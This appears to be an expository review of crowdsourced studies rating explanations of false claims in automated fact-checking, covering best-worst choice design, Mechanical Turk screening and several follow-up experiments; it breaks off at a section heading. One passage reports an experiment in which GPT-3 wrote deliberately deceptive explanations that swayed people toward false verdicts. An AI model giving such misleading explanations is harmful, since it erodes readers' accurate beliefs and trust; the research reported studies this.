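# Asking Crowdworkers Which Explanation of a False Claim Is Best and Worst: Study Design, Attention Checks and Sample Limits

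## What these studies ask people to do, and one study in detail

Automated fact-checking software takes a claim (any statement that someone could check), looks for evidence on it and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Some systems also write an explanation of the verdict, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. The quality of these explanations is hard to measure. Automatic scores often agree only weakly with human opinion, as Hsu, Dai and colleagues note in *Is Explanation the Cure?*, so researchers ask people directly. They recruit members of the public through a website, pay each a small sum, show them a false claim with several explanations of why it is false, and ask which explanation is best and which is worst.

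Raters judge the explanations, and a rater who finds the work and gets paid for it through an online platform is a crowdworker. In *Ask to Know More*, Dai, Hsu and colleagues (2022) ran two surveys of this kind with 1,050 crowdworkers. They reported that people prefer an explanation of the form "if the claim had said this instead of that, it would be correct" to a summary of the evidence. Their appendices describe the procedure almost step by step, which makes the study a good one to examine in detail.

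### From a verdict to an explanation

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated fact-checking into four stages: finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict from that evidence, and producing a justification, or explanation. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) counts only the first three as standard and treats justification as an emerging extra step for "explainable" fact-checking. Much of the research has covered only the stages up to the verdict.

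Most fact-checking models are neural networks, and it is hard to see from outside how a neural network reached its answer. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, argue that systems need justifications to be effective and trustworthy. Dai and colleagues focus on the reader instead, arguing that fact-checking works only if people understand the verdict. A sentence about who did what, where and when can be wrong in any of those details, and the label "false" does not show which.

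Most generated explanations have been summaries. An extractive summary copies the sentence or sentences from the evidence that a model ranks as most important, while an abstractive summary condenses the evidence into new wording. Hsu and colleagues point out that both kinds can miss the mistake in a claim, because a summary aims to represent the evidence as a whole, and the main point of the evidence may have nothing to do with that mistake.

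A counterfactual is a thought about how things would have gone under some other condition, such as a beaten runner's belief that a better night's sleep would have won the race. For a false claim, the condition is a change of wording, and the counterfactual explanation names the part to replace and what to put there. Dai and colleagues chose this form because psychologists consider such reasoning, which picks out one difference and leaves the rest alone, close to the way people ordinarily look for causes.

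### How a crowdsourcing platform works

Dai and colleagues recruited their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where "requesters" posted small tasks and "workers" chose which ones to do. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). Kauffman, who came to the site in 2015 after a serious illness and relied on it as a full-time job, describes the work in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). The tasks included surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work. Kauffman says the pay was typically low, though a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines.

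The unit of work was the Human Intelligence Task (HIT), which Amazon's *FAQs* from before the closure define as a single, self-contained task that a worker can complete for a reward. A twenty-minute survey could be one HIT. Requesters wrote the tasks and could host them on their own servers, so a researcher could build an ordinary web survey and use Mechanical Turk only to find and pay people. Requesters had 30 days to approve or reject a submitted HIT, and workers were paid only after approval. Requesters could reject work that seemed wrong or ignored the instructions, and add a bonus for work that seemed especially good.

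Those decisions formed a record that later requesters could use to filter workers. Amazon's technical documentation page *QualificationRequirement* defines a worker's approval rate as the percentage of submitted assignments that requesters approved. The system showed 100 per cent for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions, since one early rejection would otherwise have lowered the figure by many points. A researcher who required only a 95 per cent approval rate would therefore have admitted every newcomer. Amazon advised also requiring more than 100 approved tasks, and Dai and colleagues did so.

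It is not certain whose approvals the rate counted. The technical page refers to all the assignments a worker had submitted, but Amazon's guide for requesters, *Selecting eligible workers*, describes the rate in terms of work done for the requester who sets the filter. Either way, the rate reflects requesters' decisions, and a requester in a hurry might approve everything. Amazon also approved any work still pending at the closure that a requester had left untouched for 30 days.

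The location filter was even weaker, because it relied on the location that workers gave when they opened their accounts. Amazon did verify identities, but filtering for "United States" did not confirm that a worker was there on the day of the survey.

### The claims and the five explanations

The false claims in the study came from FEVER, a dataset that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Trained annotators received a sentence from the opening section of a popular page and wrote short claims, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims in one of six ways: paraphrasing, negating, swapping in a similar or a dissimilar entity, or making the claim more general or more specific. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded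 the sentences that justified the label. The dataset contains 185,445 claims. On a sample that five annotators each labelled, agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These claims are convenient for experiments because they are short (about nine words on average), each refuted one has a known error, and a person has already chosen the evidence. They are also artificial, because nobody made them to deceive. Dai and colleagues started with the 29,563 refuted claims in the training set, dropped 212 that had no evidence attached, and drew 500 at random from the rest.

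The study's program produced a counterfactual for each claim in three steps. First, it picked up to ten keywords from the claim and turned each into a question. For example, for a claim that misstates the growth of Istanbul's population, the questions include which city is the largest in Turkey and how much Istanbul's population has increased since the 1950s. Second, the program answered each question from the human-chosen evidence and used another model, trained to recognise when one text contradicts another, to find the answer that contradicted the claim most strongly. For Istanbul that was "Tenfold". Third, it expanded the answer into a full sentence and fitted that sentence into a fixed template.

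The three templates treat the original error differently. The affirmative template gives the correct sentence and the words of the claim it should replace. The negative template repeats the whole false claim after a "not" and adds the correct sentence. The mixed template negates the claim and adds only the part that has to change.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with one extractive and one abstractive method from earlier papers. They rebuilt both from the published descriptions because the earlier teams had not released their code. The original abstractive system was trained on health texts, but its replacement was an off-the-shelf model trained on news articles. The abstract's claim of beating "state-of-the-art methods" refers to these reconstructions. Every explanation was one sentence long, so that no option carried much more information than another.

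The paper's example is the claim "Black Panther is exclusively a comic book." Its five explanations are listed below, with the longer ones paraphrased.

| Type | What the rater would read | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative counterfactual | If we were to say that Black Panther is a forthcoming American superhero film about the Marvel character, instead of "exclusively a comic book", the claim would be correct. | 1 and 2 |
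| Negative counterfactual | If we were to say not (the false claim, in full) but instead (the sentence about the film), the claim would be correct. | 1 |
| Mixed counterfactual | If we were to say that Black Panther is NOT exclusively a comic book but a forthcoming film about the Marvel character, the claim would be correct. | 1 |
| Extractive summary | The film comes out in the United States, in IMAX, on 16 February 2018. | 2 |
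| Abstractive summary | Black Panther is a forthcoming American superhero film about the Marvel character. | 2 |

The abstractive summary here is identical, except for capitalization, to the sentence inside the affirmative counterfactual. A rater choosing between the two would have been comparing a fact with the same fact in wording that ties it to the claim. This is a fair but narrow test of that wording. All the options except the negative and mixed forms leave the reader to infer from a film about the character that the comic book is not the only thing by that name. All five rely on a Wikipedia snapshot from June 2017, so they describe the film as forthcoming, though it had been out for years by the time the paper appeared.

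The summaries did worse on the paper's other example, the claim that LGBT is not an acronym containing the word "lesbian". The extractive summary was about the diversity the initialism is meant to emphasise, and the abstractive one was about its descent from the older "LGB". Neither addresses the error, while the counterfactuals all spell out what the letters stand for.

Dai and colleagues checked all 500 of the program's counterfactuals by hand and accepted one only if it was grammatical and gave enough information to refute the claim. They accepted 350, or 70 per cent. Of the 150 they rejected, 108 failed because of the program, most often because it had asked the wrong question or found the wrong answer, and 42 failed because of problems in the FEVER data.

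### What the raters did

Dai and colleagues recruited 425 workers for Survey 1 and 625 for Survey 2. Workers had to be at least 18, have an approval rate of at least 95 per cent over more than 100 tasks, and be in the United States according to their accounts. An ethics board approved the study beforehand. The two surveys followed the same procedure and differed only in the explanations. Survey 1 compared the three counterfactual forms, and Survey 2 compared the winning form with the two summaries.

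Each rater worked through five false claims. One claim with its set of explanations, judged once by one rater, makes one trial. The first trial served as practice, and Dai and colleagues discarded it, which left at most four usable trials per person. A trial ran like this:

1. The rater read the claim and answered whether they had seen or heard it before.
2. The rater scored its accuracy from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"), without yet knowing that it was false.
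3. The survey page then revealed that the claim had been classified as fake.
4. Three explanations appeared together. A set of three like this is a triad.
5. The rater picked the best explanation of why the claim was fake, and then, from the same three in the same order, the worst. Half the raters answered the "worst" question first.
6. For each pick the rater chose one aspect of the explanation, such as its accuracy, as the main reason, and added a reason in their own words.

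Raters picked the best and worst explanations from a set, a task called a best-worst choice. The choice was forced, because raters could not answer that two explanations were equally good or that none was good enough. Questions on topics such as age, education and politics came at the end. The survey also included an attention check, a question with a known right answer that Dai and colleagues used to find people who were not reading.

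Each rater received $2.50 for about 20 minutes, or $7.50 an hour. In the ethics statement, the pay is justified instead by the average time for a single comparison, 20 seconds. Ten comparisons at that speed take just over three minutes, so raters must have spent most of their time reading, scoring and writing reasons.

### Which explanation they picked as best

After heavy exclusions, 988 responses remained in Survey 1 and 965 in Survey 2. In Survey 1, raters chose the affirmative counterfactual as best in 0.40 of responses, the negative one in 0.32 and the mixed one in 0.28. Random choice would have given each about a third. Dai and colleagues tested the gap with a chi-square statistic, which grows as the counts move away from an even split. They obtained 21.95, whereas random choice among three options would produce a value above 5.99 only about one time in twenty. Counts of 395, 316 and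 277 reproduce both the printed shares and that statistic. Survey 1 included only claims whose counterfactuals had no program errors, because it was meant to compare the three forms at their best.

Dai and colleagues suggest that the affirmative form did best because it opens with new evidence, whereas the other two open by negating the claim. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The forms also differ in length and in how much of the false claim they repeat.

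The gap was wider in Survey 2. The affirmative counterfactual received 0.44 of the best picks, compared with 0.27 for the extractive summary and 0.28 for the abstractive summary (chi-square 51.84). It also received the fewest worst picks. Its lead is real but moderate, since raters picked one of the two summaries as best more than half the time.

This time Dai and colleagues had left the faulty counterfactuals in, to imitate a real system that makes mistakes. When they repeated the analysis without them, on 683 responses, the counterfactual's share was again 0.44. They take this as a sign that counterfactual explanations are robust to system errors. But the equal shares also mean that raters must have chosen the counterfactual at about the same rate in the 282 trials where Dai and colleagues had themselves marked it as wrong or inadequate. Some of the faults were probably small. Even so,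 because raters' preference did not fall when the explanation was bad, it is weak evidence that they were judging whether the explanation was right.

### Familiarity, and two versions of the paper

Dai and colleagues expected prior familiarity with a claim to matter, because people tend to believe what they have heard before. Raters said they had seen or heard the claim in 581 of 988 responses in Survey 1 and in 480 of 965 in Survey 2. Those numbers are high, given that annotators had made up the claims from Wikipedia pages. Perhaps raters meant that they knew the subject (most people have heard of Black Panther), or perhaps some clicked "yes" without much thought. Raters also rated the false claim as real in 633 of the Survey 1 responses, before they learned the verdict.

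The paper's two versions differ slightly on whether familiarity with a claim changed which explanation people chose. Dai and colleagues posted a preprint on 10 June 2022, revised it four days later, and published the final version that August in the proceedings of KDD, a data mining conference. The design, counts, shares and stated limits are the same in both. For the effect of familiarity on the best choice in Survey 1, both versions have a chi-square of 11.16, with p < 0.05 in the preprint and p = 0.004 in the final version. In the preprint's discussion, Dai and colleagues conclude that the affirmative counterfactual does well whether or not people know the claim. In the final version, they write instead of the "limited impact of familiarity".

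The later wording fits the data better, and even the significant result in Survey 1 is doubtful. Weighting the published subgroup shares by group size gives best-choice shares of 40, 32 and 28 per cent for familiar claims and 41, 32 and 28 per cent for unfamiliar ones, which are almost identical. For Survey 2, the same calculation gives 41, 27 and 31 per cent against 47, 28 and 25, and testing that difference gives a statistic of about 4.6, below the 5.99 threshold. Both versions give 15.39 as the statistic showing that familiarity mattered in Survey 2, but a page later the same figure appears as the test of whether people familiar with the claims had a favourite. The shares support the second use. Both versions also print two figures on familiarity and belief (416 of 480 and 242 of 346) under Survey 1 that belong to the tables for Survey 2. These problems don't affect the main result, because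 the affirmative counterfactual led in both groups.

### What the authors concluded, and where they drew the line

Dai and colleagues conclude that counterfactual explanations outperform summaries, and in the abstract they call theirs "the most helpful". They name three limits. They tested only on FEVER, and results might differ for claims from real news articles. They recruited only Mechanical Turk workers, who tend to be young and well educated and do not represent the country. Their program runs in steps, each depending on the last, so a wrong question at the start spoils the final explanation.

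Being picked as the best explanation doesn't show that an explanation is the most helpful, and the same four researchers later tested whether the form raters liked best corrects people's beliefs. Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in the affirmative template for false political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They then measured whether beliefs changed, in a study that kept 215 participants from Prolific, another recruitment site. People who read the explanations judged the false claims correctly 41 per cent of the time before and 77 per cent after. For people who saw only a warning label, the figures were 40 and 72 per cent, and the difference between the two groups was well within chance. At least a day later, the figures were 69 per cent for explanations and 66 per cent for labels, against 38 per cent for people who had seen neither. The explanations therefore did not correct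 beliefs measurably better than a label that explained nothing. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the stop sign they placed beside both the label and the explanation drew attention away from the text, so the result may understate what a well-presented explanation can do.

Anyone running a study like this faces the same design choices as Dai and colleagues, most of which could have been made differently. In the procedure they describe, raters got no definition of "best" and were asked for a reason only after choosing. Raters picked the best and worst of three explanations and could name the same one as both. The study could instead have asked them to rate each explanation or choose between two. The order of the explanations was random, and half the raters saw the "worst" question first. Dai and colleagues kept or excluded raters' answers based on one announced attention check. The raters were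 people who passed three filters and chose to take the task, and much of the screening relied on the platform's approval records. The analysis counted every response as a separate vote, although one rater could submit four.

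## What "best explanation" means to a rater

Dai and colleagues give three descriptions of what their raters' choices measured. One of their research questions is how well counterfactuals "best explain" why a piece of news is fake. They also call counterfactuals "more acceptable" than summaries in their list of contributions and "the most helpful" in their abstract. All three descriptions are based on the same clicks. But people can accept an explanation that doesn't help them, and an explanation that helps one reader may be useless to another, so it matters what the raters had in mind when they clicked.

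### Six qualities and one awkward example

A rater could be judging at least six things, the most obvious of which is clarity. An explanation can also be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, or factually correct, meaning that its statements are true. It is faithful if it reflects the evidence or reasoning that produced the verdict. It is useful if people judge the claim more accurately with it than without it, and it has a lasting effect on belief if they still do so days later.

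These qualities often occur together, but not always. One example comes from the material that Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) used in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* to test whether language models cite the right evidence. The claim, which spread with a photograph on Facebook, is that the typical anglerfish is seven feet long. One numbered evidence passage traces the photograph to a 2012 exhibit at the Australian Museum. Another describes how the museum's team built an "oversized anglerfish" by welding a metal frame, sculpting material over it and painting it by hand.

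Suppose a system writes that the claim is false because the fish in the photograph is a model, which the team welded, sculpted and painted for an exhibit. The sentence is fluent and true, but the system cites the passage about the photograph's origin, which contains nothing about how the team built the model.

| Quality | Question | The anglerfish explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Can the reader follow it? | Yes |
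| Plausibility | Does the reader believe it? | Probably, and the citation may help |
| Factual correctness | Are its statements true? | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Does it reflect the evidence or reasoning behind the verdict? | No, since the cited passage does not support the sentence |
| Usefulness | Does the reader judge the claim better with it? | Partly |
| Lasting change of belief | Does the reader still judge the claim better days later? | Unknown until someone asks again |

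A rater who sees only the explanation can't notice the wrong citation, because that would require opening the cited passage. A careful rater could, however, spot the problem with "partly" from the explanation alone. Neither passage gives the length of a typical anglerfish, so the reader learns that the photograph proves nothing but still has to take the verdict on trust.

An explanation's plausibility is separate in principle, not just in unusual cases, from its faithfulness to a system's reasoning. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) show this with a thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. Suppose an explanation convinces users and correctly describes how a system reached its answer. If a second system reaches that answer by a different route and is given the same explanation, users will find it just as convincing because nothing they can see has changed, but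 it will not describe how the second system works. Ratings of the text alone therefore cannot measure faithfulness.

In many studies, the program that writes the explanation didn't reach the verdict, so there is no such reasoning to be faithful to. In the survey by Dai and colleagues, the program wrote explanations only for claims that FEVER's annotators had already labelled as refuted. Xing and colleagues also gave their language models the verdict as an input. In both cases, "faithful" can only mean true to the evidence. *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano's (2023) doctoral thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, describes E-BART, a model that jointly predicts how truthful a statement is and writes the explanation, and evaluates it with automatic measures and human judges. With a model like that, it at least makes sense to ask whether the explanation matches the reasoning. The joint design doesn't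 guarantee that it does, since a model could still write down a reason that played no part in its prediction.

### From "picked as best" to "helps people understand"

Most readers of a study like this want to conclude that the winning explanation helps people understand why the claim is false. To get there from a share of best picks, they need five premises:

1. By "best", raters meant best at showing why the claim is false.
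2. Raters could tell whether an explanation did this correctly.
3. An explanation that seems to explain something leaves its reader understanding more.
4. What works for people who already know the verdict works for people who doubt it.
5. The winner is better than no explanation at all.

Dai and colleagues asked for the best explanation of why the claim was fake, which is narrower than asking which text raters liked. But they didn't define "best", so a rater in a hurry could pick whatever read well. They cite psychologists who argue that counterfactuals are more persuasive and entertaining when people use them to explain something, so raters may have chosen them because they enjoyed the form. Raters also had to name a main reason for their choice, such as accuracy, and add a comment in their own words. This is useful evidence, but they gave it after choosing, and someone who picked the smoothest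 sentence could still tick "accuracy" in good faith.

The results of Survey 2 suggest that many raters could not tell a correct explanation from a faulty one, or did not try, since the counterfactual won about the same share of best picks whether or not faulty explanations were included. Soprano found in a series of large crowdsourcing studies that non-experts' judgments of truthfulness often align with those of experts. But those workers were judging statements, and they ran searches and relied on sources, which Soprano analyzed. Raters in the counterfactual study had only a claim, a verdict and three sentences. Unless they already knew the subject, they had to judge correctness by how each sentence sounded.

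The step from seeming to explain to actually explaining is, I think most people would agree, the one that feels safest.

There is direct evidence against it, though. Schuff and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision-support systems as more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other. An older study by Scharrer and colleagues found that lay people who read easy scientific arguments were more convinced, and more inclined to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge, than those who read difficult ones. Schuff and colleagues also give the best reason to ask about preference, which is that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would have helped them. So preference matters on a website where nobody has to read the explanation, but it can't replace a test of understanding.

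Another difficulty is that raters learned the claim was false before they saw any explanation, so some may have picked the sentence that best restated what they had just accepted. In Survey 1, most had scored the claim as real a moment earlier, so they were the people whose minds an explanation should change. But raters didn't score the claim's accuracy again after reading the explanations, so the study can't show whether any of the texts would have convinced someone who still believed the claim. Fact-checking sites also print the verdict beside the explanation, so the survey resembles real use and is a reasonable test of which text people prefer once they know the verdict.

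Finally, every rater saw three explanations and nobody saw a verdict alone, so the results rank the explanations without showing that even the top-ranked one was worth reading. When Hsu and colleagues later compared explanations with a warning label, the explanations did not correct beliefs measurably better.

### Ranking each quality separately

One remedy for a vague "best" is to ask raters several narrower questions. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* for a slightly different kind of explanation, one that tells the reader why a system is unsure of its verdict. Their method, CLUE, looks for pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict and that matter to the model's answer. CLUE-Span lists these pairs in the prompt and has the model write an explanation around them. CLUE-Span+Steering also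 shifts the model's internal attention towards those phrases while it writes. The baseline was a plain prompt that left the model to find the conflicts itself.

They tested faithfulness without raters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the model's uncertainty changed, and checked whether its explanation mentioned the new word. A faithful explanation should more often mention words that changed the uncertainty than words that didn't. Twelve insertions for each of 600 examples gave 7,200 observations per dataset, and the score is a correlation that ranges from -1 to 1. For Qwen2.5-14B, the model whose explanations the raters later saw, the plain prompt scored -0.028 on a dataset of health claims (HealthVer) and -0.080 on one closer to everyday fact-checking (DRUID). CLUE-Span scored 0.006 and 0.089, and the steered version scored 0.033 and 0.102. The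 three methods ranked in the same order on both datasets, though even 0.102 is a weak correlation.

The human study had 12 participants, all native English speakers recruited on Prolific. It used 40 claims, 20 from each dataset, with three explanations each. Each participant judged ten claims, plus two more as attention checks, so each claim had three raters, giving 120 sets of rankings. Participants saw the claim, two evidence documents, the verdict, the system's certainty as a number, and the three explanations under neutral labels in shuffled order. They ranked the explanations from first to third on each of five criteria, and could give two the same rank if they seemed almost identical.

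Helpfulness meant containing information that helps in evaluating the claim and the fact check. Coverage meant missing no important point. Non-redundancy meant including nothing repeated or irrelevant, and consistency meant not contradicting the claim or the fact check. The fifth criterion was overall quality. Participants were told to judge only from the material supplied and to imagine they were seeing the claim for the first time.

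| Criterion | Plain prompt ranked first | Either CLUE text ranked first | Mean rank, plain prompt | Mean rank, CLUE-Span | Mean rank, CLUE-Span+Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28% | 73% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency | 29% | 72% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Non-redundancy | 25% | 76% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Coverage | 28% | 72% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 33% | 68% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

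Sun and colleagues report that participants ranked CLUE's explanations first about twice as often as the baseline's, but two of the three texts in every set were CLUE's. Raters who ranked at random would also have put a CLUE text first 67 per cent of the time, and the reported figure for overall quality is 68 per cent. With 120 independent rankings, chance alone would usually give between 58 and 75 per cent, so only the result for non-redundancy falls outside that range, and only slightly. The mean ranks, where lower is better, are a fairer comparison. The plain-prompt baseline comes last on all five criteria, which is some evidence in CLUE's favour, but the gaps are small.

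The raters also agreed very little with one another. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. Sun and colleagues calculated it for each criterion on two sets of claims from each dataset and got 20 values between 0.002 and 0.494, 18 of them below 0.16. They call this agreement moderate to low and attribute it to the complexity of the task and individual differences. Time may also have mattered, because the task took about 20 minutes, which left participants less than two minutes per claim to read two documents and three explanations and make five rankings.

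The study also reports a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, because the steered version scored higher on the automatic faithfulness test while raters ranked CLUE-Span better for overall quality. The human evidence for this trade-off is very weak. The rank totals for overall quality are 229 and 231 over 120 rankings, and the steered version did better on helpfulness, coverage and non-redundancy. The thought experiment about swapping systems is a much better reason to keep faithfulness and plausibility separate.

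It is also unclear whether raters judge each criterion independently. Schuff and colleagues cite work by Clinciu and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.82 between people's ratings of an explanation's clarity and its informativeness. In their own study, 75 Mechanical Turk workers rated the output of 15 question-answering systems, ten real and five artificial. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, put ratings of whether the answer was correct in one group with automatic scores of the answer. It put ratings of the explanation's usefulness and consistency in another group, along with the system's usability. The raters seem to have distinguished a correct answer from a good explanation, but distinguished much less between the qualities that make an explanation good. Fifteen systems is a small sample for a factor analysis, but a study that asks about five criteria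 may still be measuring one general impression.

Individual comments can be more precise than the ratings. One worker in that study wrote of an explanation, "I see why the model thought it", and then complained that it provided nothing useful. The explanation helped the worker understand the system but not the world, and a single "best" button cannot record that difference.

A sensible compromise for a study of false claims is to ask one main question that spells out what "best" means, such as which text best shows what is wrong with the claim, and perhaps to add one other criterion that the researchers have reason to expect will differ. Using several criteria doesn't solve the deeper problem that a helpfulness ranking only measures how helpful a text looks. The same limit applies to a 2026 follow-up by Warren and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, in which people judged explanations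 of a model's uncertainty more helpful than the verdict and a numerical score alone.

### When people like explanations that do not help them

Researchers have to measure what people do with an explanation to find out whether it helps. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, asked crowdworkers and journalists to judge news items with the help of an AI system's truthfulness rating. They analysed 406 people in three groups. One group (133 people) saw the item and the rating, a second (140) also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third (133) saw the rating with a written explanation. People wrote these explanations, drawing on the fact-checking site Snopes, to imitate an ideal system's output.

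Written explanations and highlights both raised people's ratings of usefulness and understandability significantly above the baseline. Mean usefulness was 6.3 for written explanations and 6.1 for highlights, a difference that was not significant. Among people who saw no explanation, 20.3 per cent asked for more detail on how the system reached its score, compared with 10.0 per cent of those who saw highlights and 8.3 per cent of those who saw written explanations.

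Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, for both journalists and crowdworkers, but it also varied more from person to person. Schmitt and colleagues write at one point that explanations contributed to higher performance, but in the abstract and conclusion they write that explanations do not consistently improve it and can encourage over-reliance. The paper also gives the number of participants as 433 in one place. The safest reading is that explanations clearly improved how people felt about the system, but had an uncertain effect on how well they judged the news.

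They also asked participants how they usually decide whether an article is reliable, and about 69 per cent of the answers mentioned the source's reputation or credibility. None of the five explanations of the Black Panther claim names a source, so raters in that survey could not use the cue these participants said they relied on most.

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking* (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence), ran a larger comparison of formats with 180 Mechanical Turk workers, 30 in each of six groups. Everyone saw 12 political headlines, half of them true, with an automated checker's verdict on each. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw graphics showing how much each word had counted towards the verdict, each group in the style of a different common technique (LIME, SHAP or attention). Of the other two groups, one saw social media comments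 and the other saw excerpts from related news articles. The explanations were mock-ups, so the researchers could keep the content of the three graphics the same.

Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale, where a higher score meant closer agreement with the checker. Only the SHAP group agreed significantly more than the group that saw no explanations (3.49 against 3.24). The attention group scored 3.21, although its graphic was designed to show the same result as SHAP's in a different visual style. Explanations had no significant effect on whether people intended to share the headlines. Of the 133 usable comments about the explanations, 69 were positive and 36 were negative, and 46 people volunteered that the checker was useful.

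Lim and Perrault calculated agreement by comparing each answer with whether the headline was actually true, so agreeing with the checker was the same as being right. Their agreement scores therefore can't distinguish a person who understood the explanation from one who simply deferred to the machine. A study could only distinguish them if the checker were sometimes wrong.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to each rate either 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. About half the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw a reason, which the language model GPT-3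 had written by completing a phrase such as "This is FALSE because".

A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Reasons for wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more than reasons for right ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones.

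Danry and colleagues did not preregister that last comparison, and it measures only how far people moved. Someone who already leans towards the truth has little room to move closer and a lot of room to move away, so part of the gap may come from where people started. The finding that a reason strengthens a wrong label does not have this problem. But participants gave their second rating straight after the feedback, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting belief.

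Some of GPT-3's reasons were logically invalid, meaning that the reason could be true without the verdict following from it. Participants' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with these than with valid ones, although there was no significant difference for true headlines. This partly answers the worry that raters can't recognise a bad explanation. They seem to give less weight to explanations with some faults that are visible in the text, such as a reason that doesn't support its conclusion, but they couldn't detect the fault in the anglerfish citation from the text alone.

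Checking facts is hard for researchers too. The paper's example trivia items include the statement that a plane's black box is black, which the researchers list as true. Their example of an honest explanation describes matte black paint, and their example of a deceptive one says the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are actually orange. The error is in the trivia set and does not affect the main results, but the researchers missed it even though each of them checked the explanations independently.

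### A test that does not ask for a preference

Xing and colleagues found a way to test the link between an explanation and its evidence without asking anyone which text is better. They call it citation masking and recovery, and it works as follows:

1. A language model writes an explanation with a numbered citation for each piece of evidence.
2. The researchers pick one evidence passage at random and delete its number from the explanation.
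3. A person reads the claim, the verdict, the evidence and the explanation, and marks every sentence that ought to cite the chosen passage. The person can also answer that no sentence should.
4. The researchers compare the marked sentences with those that originally carried the number.

The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the proportion of marked sentences that were right with the proportion of right sentences that the person marked. In the anglerfish example, a reader looking for the sentence that belongs with the exhibit passage would have no reason to mark a sentence about welding. The wrong citation would lower the score even if the explanation read well.

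They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 write explanations for 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of fact-checked claims with numbered evidence. Each model worked once from evidence people selected and once from evidence it selected itself. In the final round, 68 Mechanical Turk workers did the recovery task, with five people per claim. GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.63 with human-selected evidence and 0.74 with its own. GPT-3.5 scored 0.52 and 0.53, and LLaMA2 scored 0.49 in both cases.

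A good citation can get a low score if the worker makes a mistake or if two passages support the same sentence equally well. The test also doesn't measure factual correctness, since an explanation can cite its evidence perfectly when the evidence is wrong.

The same workers also rated, from 0 to 100, how much each explanation helped clarify whether the claim was true. With human-selected evidence, GPT-3.5's explanations got the highest rating, 72.5 against 66.9 for GPT-4, although their citations were less accurate. Xing and colleagues conclude that an explanation can appear helpful and still mislead. That can happen, but when the models chose their own evidence, GPT-4 came first in both helpfulness and citation accuracy. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 points.

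Because each claim needs five people, the researchers also tested whether models could replace them. Six language models did the same recovery task, as did two inference models, which judge only whether one text follows from another. The language models agreed with people much more than the inference models, which saw each sentence without the rest of the explanation. GPT-4 agreed with people most, while GPT-3.5 scored too high, giving GPT-4's explanations 0.83 where people gave them 0.63.

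The scores for GPT-4's explanations show a further problem with the substitutes:

| Who recovered the citations | Evidence selected by people | Evidence selected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA3.1 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Mistral | 0.58 | 0.49 |

People found the citations more accurate when GPT-4 had selected its own evidence, while all six language models found the opposite. Xing and colleagues conclude that human-curated evidence is essential for better explanations, based mainly on a fuller test in which the language models checked every evidence passage rather than just one per claim. In that test, GPT-4 judged that 31 per cent of its own explanations cited their sources accurately throughout when people had selected the evidence, and 9 per cent when it had selected the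 evidence itself. No people took part in the fuller test. In the smaller test, where people and models did the same task, the people's scores do not support the conclusion.

The results also depend on which model replaces the human raters. Mistral rated 19 per cent of GPT-4's explanations with human-selected evidence as having accurate citations throughout, while GPT-3.5 rated 66 per cent of the same explanations that way. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so a current model might match human answers more closely. Anyone using one would still need to compare it with people on the same texts, checking both whether it agrees on average and whether it ranks the options in the same order.

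Citation recovery has a reference answer, but the question of which explanation people find best does not, because the answer is a fact about people. Danry and colleagues used GPT-4 for this second kind of question, to estimate how likely the public would be to believe each premise of an explanation. Good agreement on where a citation belongs is no evidence that a model can predict people's judgments, and a researcher who replaces raters with a model in a best-and-worst study would be assuming what the study is meant to find out.

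## Choosing the best and the worst of three

Dai and colleagues asked raters to pick the best and the worst of three texts. They could instead have asked for a score for each text or shown two texts at a time. Each method yields a different amount of information from the same reading, which matters for explanations because reading a claim and several sentences about it takes much longer than clicking a button.

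### What one screen of reading yields

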